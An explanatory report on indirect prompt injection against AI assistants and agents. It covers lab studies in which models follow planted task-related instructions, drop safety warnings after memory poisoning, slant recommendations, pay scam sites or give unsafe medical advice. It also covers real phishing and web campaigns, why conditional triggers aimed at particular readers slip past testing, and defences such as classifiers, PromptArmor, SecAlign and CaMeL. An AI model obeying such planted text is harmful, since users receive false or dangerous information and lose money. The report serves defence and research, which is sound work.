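The ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so the runs were closer to one trial repeated ten times than to ten independent trials. They used only one message and one model, and the summariser had no safeguards. Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build such a system. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that Gibney said the attack works reliably in production conditions, but the test can't support that because it did not include a production system.

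### When the planted instruction resembles the task

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the laboratory to see whether they were more likely to follow an instruction that resembled the user's request. In one example, the user asks for the common symptoms of COVID-19, and the model reads a short text that lists them. An unrelated instruction is to praise a brand of computer hardware. A related one is to list only the symptom found in severe cases, which gives a plausible but wrong answer. A third is to give the potentially harmful answer that loss of smell and taste is the most serious sign and the other symptoms are not typical.

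The table shows how often a single planted instruction succeeded in one collection of summarisation tasks.

| Model | Unrelated instruction | Related, false answer | Related, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.3% | 15.0% | 2.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.3% | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6.7% | 25.3% | 13.0% |
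| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.8% | 28.0% | 10.2% |

All seven models followed the related false instructions far more often than the unrelated ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B did so most often, even though its developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. The rates for harmful answers were lower, perhaps because models detect some dangerous claims and refuse to make them, while a wrong date or a missing symptom doesn't look dangerous.

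When Gong and colleagues tried three related instructions on each document, at least one made GPT-5.6 Sol give the false answer in 46.5% of cases. The single-attempt figures better indicate the risk that one planted email poses to one reader.

Results also depended on the material. In a collection of news articles, a single related instruction produced a false answer 1.0% of the time with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 2.3% with Claude Opus 5 and 54.7% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

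One likely reason for the difference is that related false answers are closer to what a model would write anyway. Gong and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign-70B to compare the probability of each answer the attacker wanted with that of a correct answer, given the original document without planted text. The median gap in log-probability was 53% to 74% smaller for related false answers than for unrelated ones.

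The related and unrelated instructions in the experiment had different goals, so it does not show that an attacker can make any chosen goal easier to reach by presenting it as part of the task. For example, changing a date does not help an attacker who wants a password. Human reviewers found that about 9% of a sample of answers counted as false in the language tasks were not errors. The study did not compare conditional instructions with unconditional ones.

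*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for question answering in laboratory tests of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On one collection of questions, plain instructions to do something unrelated, such as showing an advertisement or claiming that a system had failed, succeeded 49% of the time. Planted false answers to the user's question succeeded 81% of the time, and the model's score for correct answers fell from 91% to 43%.

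The false answers are hard to filter because they may contain no instruction to look for, and a filter cannot determine which of two invoice totals, for example, is correct. One defence that removes planted instructions cut the success rate from 49% to 10% for the unrelated attacks, but only from 81% to 67% for the false answers.

Geng and colleagues also tested the unrelated instructions on larger models, using another collection of questions. The instructions succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gong and colleagues reused instructions from this study as their unrelated attacks on the same collection, the attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time against both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Newer models are probably much better at resisting these attacks, although some of the difference may be because Gong and colleagues also told the models that the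 documents were untrusted. Models are still much less resistant to related false instructions.

### Leaving out the warning

In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) measured omissions in the laboratory using 100 everyday decisions in areas such as health, money, law and safety. The user first asked an assistant to summarise a news article containing one visible line addressed to AI assistants. The line was meant to make the assistant remember that the user preferred very short answers and did not want warnings. The user later asked an unrelated question while the assistant's notes from the first conversation were still in its memory.

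Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved the false preference every time. Their later answers left out at least one critical piece of information in 93% and 84% of cases, respectively, compared with 21% and 7% when the same article did not contain the planted line. At least 97% of these omissions came with no sign that anything was missing.

One question was about where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The assistant's memory recorded that the user had an attached garage. With the false preference in memory, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning." It left out the warning not to run a generator indoors or in an attached garage, where carbon monoxide can build up. The answer could be entirely true, so checking it for false statements would not reveal the missing warning.

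The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave essentially the same answers with and without the planted line. The false preference had no condition, so it shortened answers on every subject. Gemini's typical answer fell from 482 words to 4, which many users would notice. A preference that applied only to questions about one product would be harder to notice, but Cahyono did not test one.

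### Slanted recommendations

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested how far one edited web page could change a ranked list, such as the best hotels near a landmark. They saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had found for a request. They then edited one page to promote a chosen business and gave the model the same pages in the same order. An automated attacker could revise its edit up to 20 times.

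The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The successful edits worked about 80% of the time on average when the researchers tried them again in new sessions. Plain claims that the business was the best, or ready-made lists with it at the top, were generally more effective than instructions to the model. The edits did not depend on who was asking. This was a laboratory test with saved pages, so it does not show whether an edited page would still work in a live search.

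Companies have tried something similar on real users. On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) reported that websites were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind in links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. The instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so it is harder for the model to recognise as untrusted than text in a web page. It is still prompt injection, because the user did not knowingly authorise it.

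Most of the published examples would apply to any later conversation where the company was relevant. Some named a subject, such as cryptocurrency and finance, which acts as an implicit condition. None singled out a particular reader.

Microsoft found that companies had tried to change assistants' answers with these prompts, but it did not measure whether they succeeded. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The post describes two hypothetical cases, one in which a finance chief signs a multi-million contract on an assistant's biased advice, and another in which a user's news summaries all come from one outlet.

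Measuring whether planted text works would require comparing the assistant's answers with and without it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) added a hidden request for a positive review to two rejected research papers and asked GPT-4o to review them. The reviews were positive, but GPT-4o also rated the papers very highly without the hidden request. Likewise, an assistant that recommends a company after reading planted text might have recommended it anyway.

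### Keeping a false claim on topic

An attacker can limit a false claim to questions on one topic, which keeps it out of answers where it would look strange. For example, a supplier's contract might require 90 days' notice to cancel, while planted text tells the assistant to say 30 days, but only if the user asks about cancelling.

The condition also makes spot checks less likely to expose the attack. If a user asks ten questions, one of them about cancelling, and checks two random answers against the contract, the chance of checking the false one is 20%. The other answers are correct, so the checks will probably make the user trust the assistant more.

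A topic condition might also make the model more likely to follow the planted instruction. When the condition is met, the instruction resembles the user's request, and Gong and colleagues found that models follow such instructions much more often. The effect of a topic condition is inferred from this finding, because nobody appears to have tested the same false claim with and without one.

### One document, different accounts

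Rehberger's 2024 test on the live Copilot product is still the clearest demonstration that readers of the same document can receive different facts. Only one of three readers got the changed university name. No published test appears to have given different readers conflicting accounts of something that mattered to them, such as the terms of a contract.

Planted text can also lead an assistant to give different users different arguments without containing a condition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that use a person's notes and preferences to make suggestions in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*. In their laboratory test, a supplier planted text in its product description that was the same for every user. The text told the assistant to focus on that product, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The supplier knew nothing about the users, but the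 assistant could use what it knew about each of them to give a personal reason to choose the product.

With GPT-5 as the assistant, this increased the share of users who approved the product by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the software environment. The users were language models, so the figures may not apply to people. The facts about the product also stayed the same, so the test measured slanted advice, not false information.

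### What differing accounts would mean for detection: inference

Targeting fewer readers leaves fewer people who could notice a false claim. Readers who compare summaries may still find the error, but only if some of them received the true version.

Suppose eight managers each ask an assistant to summarise the same report, and the planted instruction works perfectly. Each manager has an independent 10% chance of checking the figure against the report. If t of the n readers receive the false version, the chance that two readers picked at random have different versions is

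P(different) = 2t(n − t) / (n(n − 1))

| Managers who receive the false figure | Chance that at least one of them checks the report | Chance that two random managers have different figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 34% | 57% |
| 8 | 57% | 0% |

An attacker who targets a single manager has the best chance that nobody checks the figure against the source, but risks discovery if that manager discusses it with a colleague. A reader who works alone, or who reads the report just before making a decision, would be a safer target for the attacker.

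Comparing summaries works best for detecting changed facts. If one manager's summary gives sales of $4 million and another's gives $6 million, either one is wrong or they refer to different things. An omission could go unnoticed, because people expect summaries to leave out different details. Asking both assistants again might not help, since each could repeat its own version, so the managers would have to check the report itself.

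Two readers seeing different figures would not prove that someone had targeted either of them. An unconditional instruction that worked 60% of the time, independently for each reader, would also give two readers different versions 48% of the time.

Targeting particular readers may also make the attack less effective. Caville and colleagues found that plain false claims generally worked better than instructions, but a plain claim is the same for every reader whose assistant retrieves the document. To give the finance director one figure and everyone else another, the attacker has to plant an instruction, which models may resist more and filters may detect.

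### Political, health and financial claims

Nobody appears to have published a test in which one article gave conservative and liberal readers different political summaries. The closest test is *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers told models to write summaries with a liberal or conservative slant. They put the instruction directly in the prompt, so the test did not show whether text planted in a news article could produce the same slant. The slant also did not depend on the reader's views.

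*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with planted instructions, compared with 4 of 108 without them. In a smaller test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 conversations.

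These rates are far higher than those for harmful answers in Gong and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues tested older models and used software to add the instructions to the patient's own messages, as malicious code in a browser might. The models therefore received the instructions with the user's authority, which a sentence planted in a medical leaflet would have less of. Some of the instructions were tailored to the patient's medical condition, but the attack software did the tailoring, so the model did not have to decide whether an instruction applied.

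Financial details have been tested more directly, including the false invoice amount in Forcepoint's email. Gong and colleagues also tested assistants that could use tools. In one banking example, the instruction planted in a transaction is to set up a recurring payment of 51.0 instead of 50.0. A customer would see the expected payment going to the expected account and might never notice the difference of 1.0. Across the collection of banking, travel and office tasks that includes this example, a single related instruction made the assistant take a wrong step in 3.4% of cases with Claude Opus 5 and 16.4% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

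## What has been found in real attacks?

Criminals have put text meant for AI systems into real phishing emails and scam websites, and companies have planted recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons. There is little evidence that the criminals' text has worked on anyone's assistant. Outside laboratories, the only common condition in planted text is that the reader is an AI.

### Phishing emails with text for an AI

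Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports an analysis that Barracuda, an email security company, published on 7 October. The phishing email it examined had a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen passwords or malicious software if opened. Hidden instructions in the email could make an AI assistant describe it as genuine or urgent. A recipient who had overlooked the email might then go back to it because of the assistant's summary.

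The email's arrival in an inbox is no evidence that the planted text worked, because the email also used older methods of getting past filters. Its sender and recipient addresses were the same, it came from a public-sector domain, and it used a password-protected file, which security software has trouble inspecting.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no case of an assistant following the instructions. It also doesn't say that the instructions depended on who was reading. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. This is close to the false summaries researchers have produced in laboratories, but the article names no victim and gives no outcome. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already reported prompts hidden in harmless-looking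 emails.

Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, give more detail about a phishing email that their company, Sublime Security, came across. The visible part addressed the target by name, mentioned the target's employer and linked to a supposed shared document. After a long blank space, the email continued with text that imitated the information a web browser gives its AI assistant. Sublime believes the attacker wanted to distract an AI-based security filter from the phishing link.

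That purpose is inferred. The planted text gives no clear command and ends with a statement about ignoring embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar suggest that part of it may instead have been a marker to identify the phishing kit. The attacker may also have used an AI tool to write the email and accidentally pasted in some of the tool's text. Sublime's product flagged the email as malicious, and the post does not report that the text helped the email get past any other filter.

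Scholten and Filar report that almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees in real attacks tries to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools. If other companies' customers receive similar mail, attackers have mostly tried to get past the filter and have made little use of the recipient's assistant. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, describes a possible earlier case, in which a fake password warning came with text apparently meant for automated security analysis.

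Some phishing emails contain hidden text that only makes them look more like ordinary mail. CyberMaterial describes other research by Sublime, which found invisible passages copied from newsletters and published fiction. These passages aren't prompt injection because they give the model no instructions, but a count of "AI-targeted" emails could include many emails that contain them.

### Websites that try to make agents pay

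Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two real campaigns aimed at AI agents, assistants that can browse, pay and do other tasks on their own. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for programming software. Hidden text told any agent working on a coding problem that it needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and gave it ways to pay. The same operator had ten software projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites.

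Zscaler, a security company, built its own agent and tested it with 26 models in a sandbox where no real money could move. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, and Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model.

The evidence that the scam made money is weak. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the site requested. Even a matching payment could have come from a person, because the site offered human visitors the same payment options. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a software-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not establish any.

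The second campaign was closer to misinformation. A fake copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official site. Zscaler gave models the page and asked which sites they could trust for DeBank. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when given other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. No model accepted it when the real site was included. An assistant that looks up the official address first would therefore be much harder to fool this way.

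Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, has found similar attempts. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The team knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an AI ad reviewer in actual use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes another planted instruction, this one to pay $5,000. It could work only on an agent with access to the user's money.

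### Tools for sale

*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals on closed forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. It is based on research that Proofpoint, an email security company, released in late July. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month and reports that the tools place instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also covered the research in August. All three articles rest on the same research, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

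An advertisement shows that someone expects to find buyers, but not that the tool works. Rapid7, a security company that has studied other criminal AI tools, notes that there is little independent verification of what many of them can do. Buyers may be paying for little more than a collection of published examples.

Almost all of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Barracuda launched an email security product in June, four months before its analysis of the phishing email (Help Net Security, *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response*, 2026). Sublime's post explains how its own software caught the attack, and Zscaler's post gives the name under which its products detect the scam sites.

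Sublime published the email's code and Zscaler listed the websites, so others can check the attacks. The companies' commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases they publish and how they describe them than to make them invent attacks. Zscaler, for example, refers to "measurable real-world impact", although its figures come from its own sandbox.

### Surveys of the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) tried to measure how common planted instructions are. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then reviewed the matches, some of them in groups, to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed prompt injection.

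They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two more search services, which scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The table breaks this total down by aim. The rows add up to more than the total because some injections had several aims.

| Aim of the planted text | Injections | Share of total | Number addressed explicitly to an AI |
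|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 739 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 987 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20% | 189 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 471 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, page or person | 1,521 | 10% | 40 |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | 1 |

The share of harmful cases depends on the definition of harm. Khodayari and colleagues class the first aim as offensive, but much of it consists of requests for random numbers or endless repetition, which would do little more than waste a user's time. The aims most relevant to misinformation and phishing are promotion and data theft, which together account for about a tenth of the total. The classification has no separate category for phishing.

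Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own pages, while visitors had placed only 1.4%, through comments and other posts. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, so the overall figure may overstate how often a typical user's assistant encounters them.

To see whether the text worked, the researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs, and checked every answer by hand. The model followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs, and in 8.0% when they received only the page's plain text. The two commercial models, one of them GPT-5.4, did so in 0.6%.

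When the researchers supplied a page's full code, it was often too long for the model to produce a usable summary, so some attacks failed without the model resisting them. In six other runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it does not measure how often an agent would pay or send data.

In April 2026, Google published a similar survey of several monthly Common Crawl collections, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge their purpose, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number were meant to steal data, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published.

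Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the number could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend. Google has a stake in the subject because it makes an assistant that these attacks target.

### Text meant only for machines

The simplest condition in real planted text is that the reader is an AI. Khodayari and colleagues found such wording in 1,228 injections, about 8% of the total, on 144 websites. Google also used a phrase of this kind as one of its search terms.

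Some websites test for AI use by including requests addressed to AI systems, which a person can ignore but a model may carry out. An application form might include a request for any AI filling it in to add an odd phrase. If a person would be unlikely to use that phrase by chance, its appearance in an application is good evidence that an AI wrote it. One real job advertisement included a request for either an open admission of being a bot or an ordinary compliment. The compliment would be very weak evidence, since a person might also write one.

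A missing phrase is also weak evidence that a person wrote the application, because many models ignore the instruction. Suppose AI wrote 300 of 1,000 applications and the instruction was followed in 10% of those 300. The employer would identify 30, and AI would still have written 28% of the remaining 970, barely less than the original 30%.

Most of the planted text in the survey did not state this condition, probably because it was already placed where machines would read it and people would not. About 87% of the injections were in places that software could read but a visitor would not see. The condition was most common in copyright notices, at 46%, and appeared in under 3% of attempts to improve a reputation. Someone forbidding AI training has a reason to address AI systems openly, while someone promoting a product has less reason to draw attention to the request.

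Text addressed to AI agents can be well meant. For example, Unit 42 put a visible notice at the top of its article asking AI agents to treat the attack examples as educational and not to follow them.

### Why no campaign against a named reader has come to light

None of the reports from Barracuda, Sublime, Zscaler, Unit 42, Google or Khodayari and colleagues describes a confirmed campaign in which the planted text depended on a named person or a job role. The fake DeBank site came closest to setting a condition on the user's query, since it listed searches for which models should rank it first. Those searches were all about DeBank, and an agent would have little reason to open the page for anything else, so the list excluded hardly anyone.

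Attackers may not need such conditions. The Sublime email was personalized for its human reader, but its text for the AI was generic. Someone who sends a false invoice to an accounts department has also chosen the readers already, and a scammer seeking payments from any agent has no reason to exclude any.

The low success rates also make conditions less attractive to attackers, since an instruction that models rarely follow will reach almost nobody if it applies to only a few readers. However, Szczepaniak and colleagues found that attacks on live products were far more successful when they waited for the user's next message. That gives attackers a reason to use delays, but not to single out particular readers.

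The other explanation is that selective attacks exist but are harder to observe. The surveys covered public web pages, while an attack on a finance director would more likely arrive in an email or a shared company document. A website can also show planted text only to chosen agents, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. A narrow attack also reaches few people who could report it.

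However, a condition does not hide the planted text from an email filter that reads the whole message. This weakens the second explanation for companies such as Barracuda and Sublime, which inspect large amounts of mail, though they may not recognise every instruction or publish every case.

Lack of need is probably the better explanation for the public web, because a page's author seldom knows who will read it. The absence of known cases is much weaker evidence for email, because Barracuda and Sublime published selected examples, and neither said how many emails it had searched or how many contained a condition.

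Khodayari and colleagues recorded conditions about whether the reader is an AI, but had no category for conditions about a person's name, role or question. Their data could therefore contain such conditions that the paper does not report. They have published the text of the injections, so another researcher could easily check for these and narrow part of this gap.

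## Why do conditional instructions slip past tests, and which defences still hold?

A company could check suspicious emails for planted instructions by opening each one with a test account and asking the assistant for a summary. This will usually miss an instruction meant for the finance director, and an analyst outside payroll would miss one meant for payroll staff.

### Why a test with the wrong reader finds nothing

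If a condition is not met and the assistant interprets it correctly, the assistant's answer is the same as it would be without the planted text in the email. Checking the answer more carefully won't help, because nothing in it is wrong. A test using a reader the condition doesn't target measures only the false-trigger rate, so it is least likely to detect the attack when the assistant applies the condition reliably.

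Suppose an email targets one of a company's 1,000 staff, and the security team tries it with 20 profiles picked at random. The chance that they include the target is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. More generally, if the condition covers t of N readers and the team tries m profiles, the chance of including at least one target is

P(included) = 1 − C(N − t, m) / C(N, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

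| Readers the condition covers (of 1,000) | Chance with 20 random profiles | Chance with 200 random profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 50 | 65% | Over 99.9% |

Even when the team includes the target, the assistant may not obey. If it obeys 60% of the time, the 2% falls to 1.2%. If the condition also requires a question on one of 50 subjects, and the team picks a subject at random for each profile, the chance of trying the right combination is 0.04%.

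A sensible team would choose profiles deliberately, perhaps starting with the people who received the email and those who can approve payments. It could also read the email's underlying text.

The other option is to check the assistant's work during use, when the real profile and request are available. If the finance director asks for a summary, the check covers that summary. This takes more computation because the check has to run for every request, not just once per email. If 1,000 employees each make 30 requests a day, a check that needs one extra model run adds 30,000 runs a day. Checking also has to continue after the assistant has read the email, since the condition may depend on a later reply.

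### Checks that replace the user's request

Some checks run at the moment of use but substitute a different request, which brings the same problem back. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, run the assistant a second time on the same retrieved text, with a neutral task in place of the user's. The neutral task normally needs no tools. If a planted instruction has taken over the assistant, its next action A should depend mainly on the untrusted text d and hardly at all on the user's request u:

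P(A | u, d) ≈ P(A | d)

The same action should therefore appear in both runs. The software turns each tool call into an embedding and raises an alert if a call in the real run is similar enough to any call from the neutral run. It keeps all the neutral run's calls because that run may carry out the planted goal several steps earlier than the real run does.

As Chang and colleagues point out, this reasoning fails when the injected instruction has a condition on the user's request, because the harmful action then depends on both u and d. In their invoice example, the assistant sends the attacker a copy only if the user asks to pay. The user may ask this in the real run, but nobody does in the neutral run, so the assistant sends nothing there and the software finds no match.

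A condition on the user's name might not escape this way, because it holds in both runs if the software gives them the same user details. This is an inference from the design, since the published tests did not use conditions on identity.

MELON has another gap that matters more for misinformation. It compares only tool calls, not the text of the assistant's answers, because that text can differ between the two runs even when an attack has succeeded. MELON would therefore miss a false invoice total in a summary, whether or not the injected instruction was conditional.

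Known-answer checks also use a substitute task. The software gives a detection model a random code and asks it to repeat the code while ignoring the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the code, an instruction in the text has probably hijacked it. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) improved this check by training the detection model to be easier to hijack, alternating between strengthening the attacks and retraining the model to catch them. The retrained model missed at most 7% of the existing attacks they tried and raised almost no false alarms, but it did worse when the planted task was the same as the user's.

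If the planted instruction applies only when someone asks about invoices, its condition isn't met during the test. The detection model therefore repeats the code as instructed, and the email passes.

A detection model that handles conditions badly might be better at catching conditional instructions. In Szczepaniak and colleagues' tests, the small model Llama-3.1-8B often acted before the condition was met, while Grok-4.20 almost never did. Acting early would have exposed the attack. Training a detector to obey too readily might produce more of these mistakes, but Liu and colleagues did not set out to test this.

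### Classifiers that read the text

An input classifier estimates from an email's wording whether it contains a planted instruction. It can detect a conditional instruction even when the condition is not met, because it analyses the text without carrying out the instruction. However, a classifier trained on immediate commands may miss conditional ones.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three published classifiers in the laboratory on instructions that depended on the user's next message. They set each classifier to flag at most about 1% of harmless material. They tested the classifiers first on separate documents, then on the material that a simulated assistant read while working. The assistant ran on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

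| Classifier | Conditional documents caught, as released | Attack success rate, as released | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 9.7% | 29.2% |

Retraining on conditional examples greatly improved the first two. PIShield got worse with the simulated assistant, but the researchers had refitted it on shortened texts and then applied it to much longer ones, so they don't consider that figure a fair measure of its design. PIShield caught the fewest documents as released, yet stopped the most attacks on the assistant. A company that chose a classifier by its score on documents would have picked the wrong one for this assistant.

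The released classifiers could detect conditional instructions to some extent. Prompt Guard 2 usually gave them higher scores than harmless documents, but at its default threshold it flagged only 16.5% of them. A lower threshold catches more but also causes more false alarms. Even a 1% false-positive rate would flag 100 of every 10,000 harmless emails.

The researchers also built their own classifier, DeFuse, which looks for the wording of a condition in overlapping windows of 15 words. It takes about a millisecond per document. Long documents cause trouble because one suspicious window is enough to flag the whole text. If each of N windows has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance for the document is

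1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A 2,000-word document with planted text has 402 windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the whole document. To keep the document's rate at 5%, the rate per window would have to be about 1 in 7,800.

DeFuse cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% when its threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of what the assistant read. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack still succeeded 25.8% of the time. How much protection a company gets therefore depends largely on how many false alarms it can tolerate.

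The classifiers were retrained on the output of the same program that generated the test attacks. When the researchers split the program's phrases so that DeFuse was tested only on phrases absent from its training data, it caught 88% of the attacks and falsely flagged 4.7% of harmless documents. They did not test it against an attacker who rewrites the text to avoid detection. All the conditions concerned a later message, so a classifier trained on these examples might miss conditions about a reader's name or job.

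### Removing planted text with a second model

An application can remove the planted part of a suspicious email and let the assistant use the rest, instead of blocking the whole email. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check the material for injected instructions and quote any it finds. Software then deletes the quoted words, even if the quote differs slightly from the original in spacing or punctuation. This second model can also consider the user's request, which helps it notice an instruction unrelated to the task.

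This method should still work when the condition is unmet, because the second model only has to recognise the instruction. It may struggle when the condition keeps the instruction on the user's subject, since a line about the invoice total, for example, looks like part of an invoice.

Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They counted an attack as successful if any of four standard wordings achieved the attacker's goal. The attack success rate was 54.5% without a defence and 0% with GPT-4.1 as PromptArmor's second model. Utility under attack rose from 64% to 72% because the assistant could continue with the user's task. GPT-4.1 was also the model under attack, so a model that often obeyed planted instructions could still find them when asked.

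PromptArmor did less well in later tests. Geng and colleagues ran it on the same collection with different models and attacks, and found that it reduced attack success from 42% to 6% but also reduced utility from 52% to 38%. Across 13 other sets of tasks, using a small open model, it reduced the success rate of plain planted instructions only from 56% to 50%. When another model rewrote the planted text based on how the defence responded, the average success rate was 92%. None of these tests isolated conditional instructions, but they show that a near-zero attack success rate on one collection is weak evidence of how a defence will perform on another.

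### Training the model to resist

A developer can also train the assistant's own model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how to build the training examples from ordinary tasks. Each example inserts the instruction from a second task at a random point in the first task's data. The model's normal answer to the first task is the preferred answer, and its answer to the second is the rejected one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained model needs no extra computation when it answers.

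In the Szczepaniak tests, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way never carried out an immediate planted command, but it carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always after the user's second message. By then, the planted text was part of the earlier conversation and no longer arrived as new, untrusted data. A model trained to ignore commands in a document it has just received may not have learned to ignore them one message later.

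Further training on conditional examples reduced attack success to 9.6%, about two-thirds lower than for the untrained model. The retrained classifiers let through slightly fewer attacks, at 7.5% and 8.1%. They did worse against immediate commands, letting through 12.9% and 8.0%, compared with 0% for the original trained model. The researchers therefore recommend using both defences. *SecAlign* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the training method, already says that the method is not a standalone solution.

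Prompt Guard 2, once retrained, let through about 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the further-trained model let through about 35%. If their failures were independent, the two together would let through about 8%, cutting the attack success rate from 34.3% with no defence to under 3%. Their failures probably overlap to some extent, so the real figure would be higher.

Resistance can also reduce a model's utility. In tests by Geng and colleagues, a model trained with a version of this method averaged 58% utility when not under attack, compared with 74% for their undefended model. Attacks using text rewritten to defeat the method succeeded 21% of the time, a lower rate than against most other defences.

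### Limits on actions hold whatever the condition

The CaMeL design separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model writes a plan from the user's request, without access to the email. A second model extracts information from the email but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each tool call against security policies.

Suppose someone in finance asks an assistant to summarise an invoice. Text planted in the invoice tells the assistant to send a copy to an outside address if the user works in finance. The condition is met, so the second model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't send the copy because the plan has no step for sending anything.

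The same argument works for any condition. If u is the request and d is the untrusted text, the planner fixes the permitted actions A(u) before anything reads d. So

actions taken ⊆ A(u), for every possible d

This covers every planted text, including one that takes effect only for a single named reader or on a particular date, so nobody has to guess the condition or recognise the attack.

The summary itself has no such protection. It is the result of some process g that uses both the request and the email:

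summary = g(u, d)

If planted text makes the assistant tell finance staff that a $500 invoice is for $50, the assistant has still followed its plan to read the invoice and report the total.

The same gap exists when the assistant writes to other people. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes one of CaMeL's policies for sending email, under which the recipients must come from the user and have permission to read everything in the message. An attacker who adds a phishing advertisement to the text without changing the recipients breaks neither rule.

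Limits on actions also depend on the user's request being specific enough to plan from. If the user tells the assistant to follow the instructions in an email, the system must either let the email influence the plan or leave the task undone.

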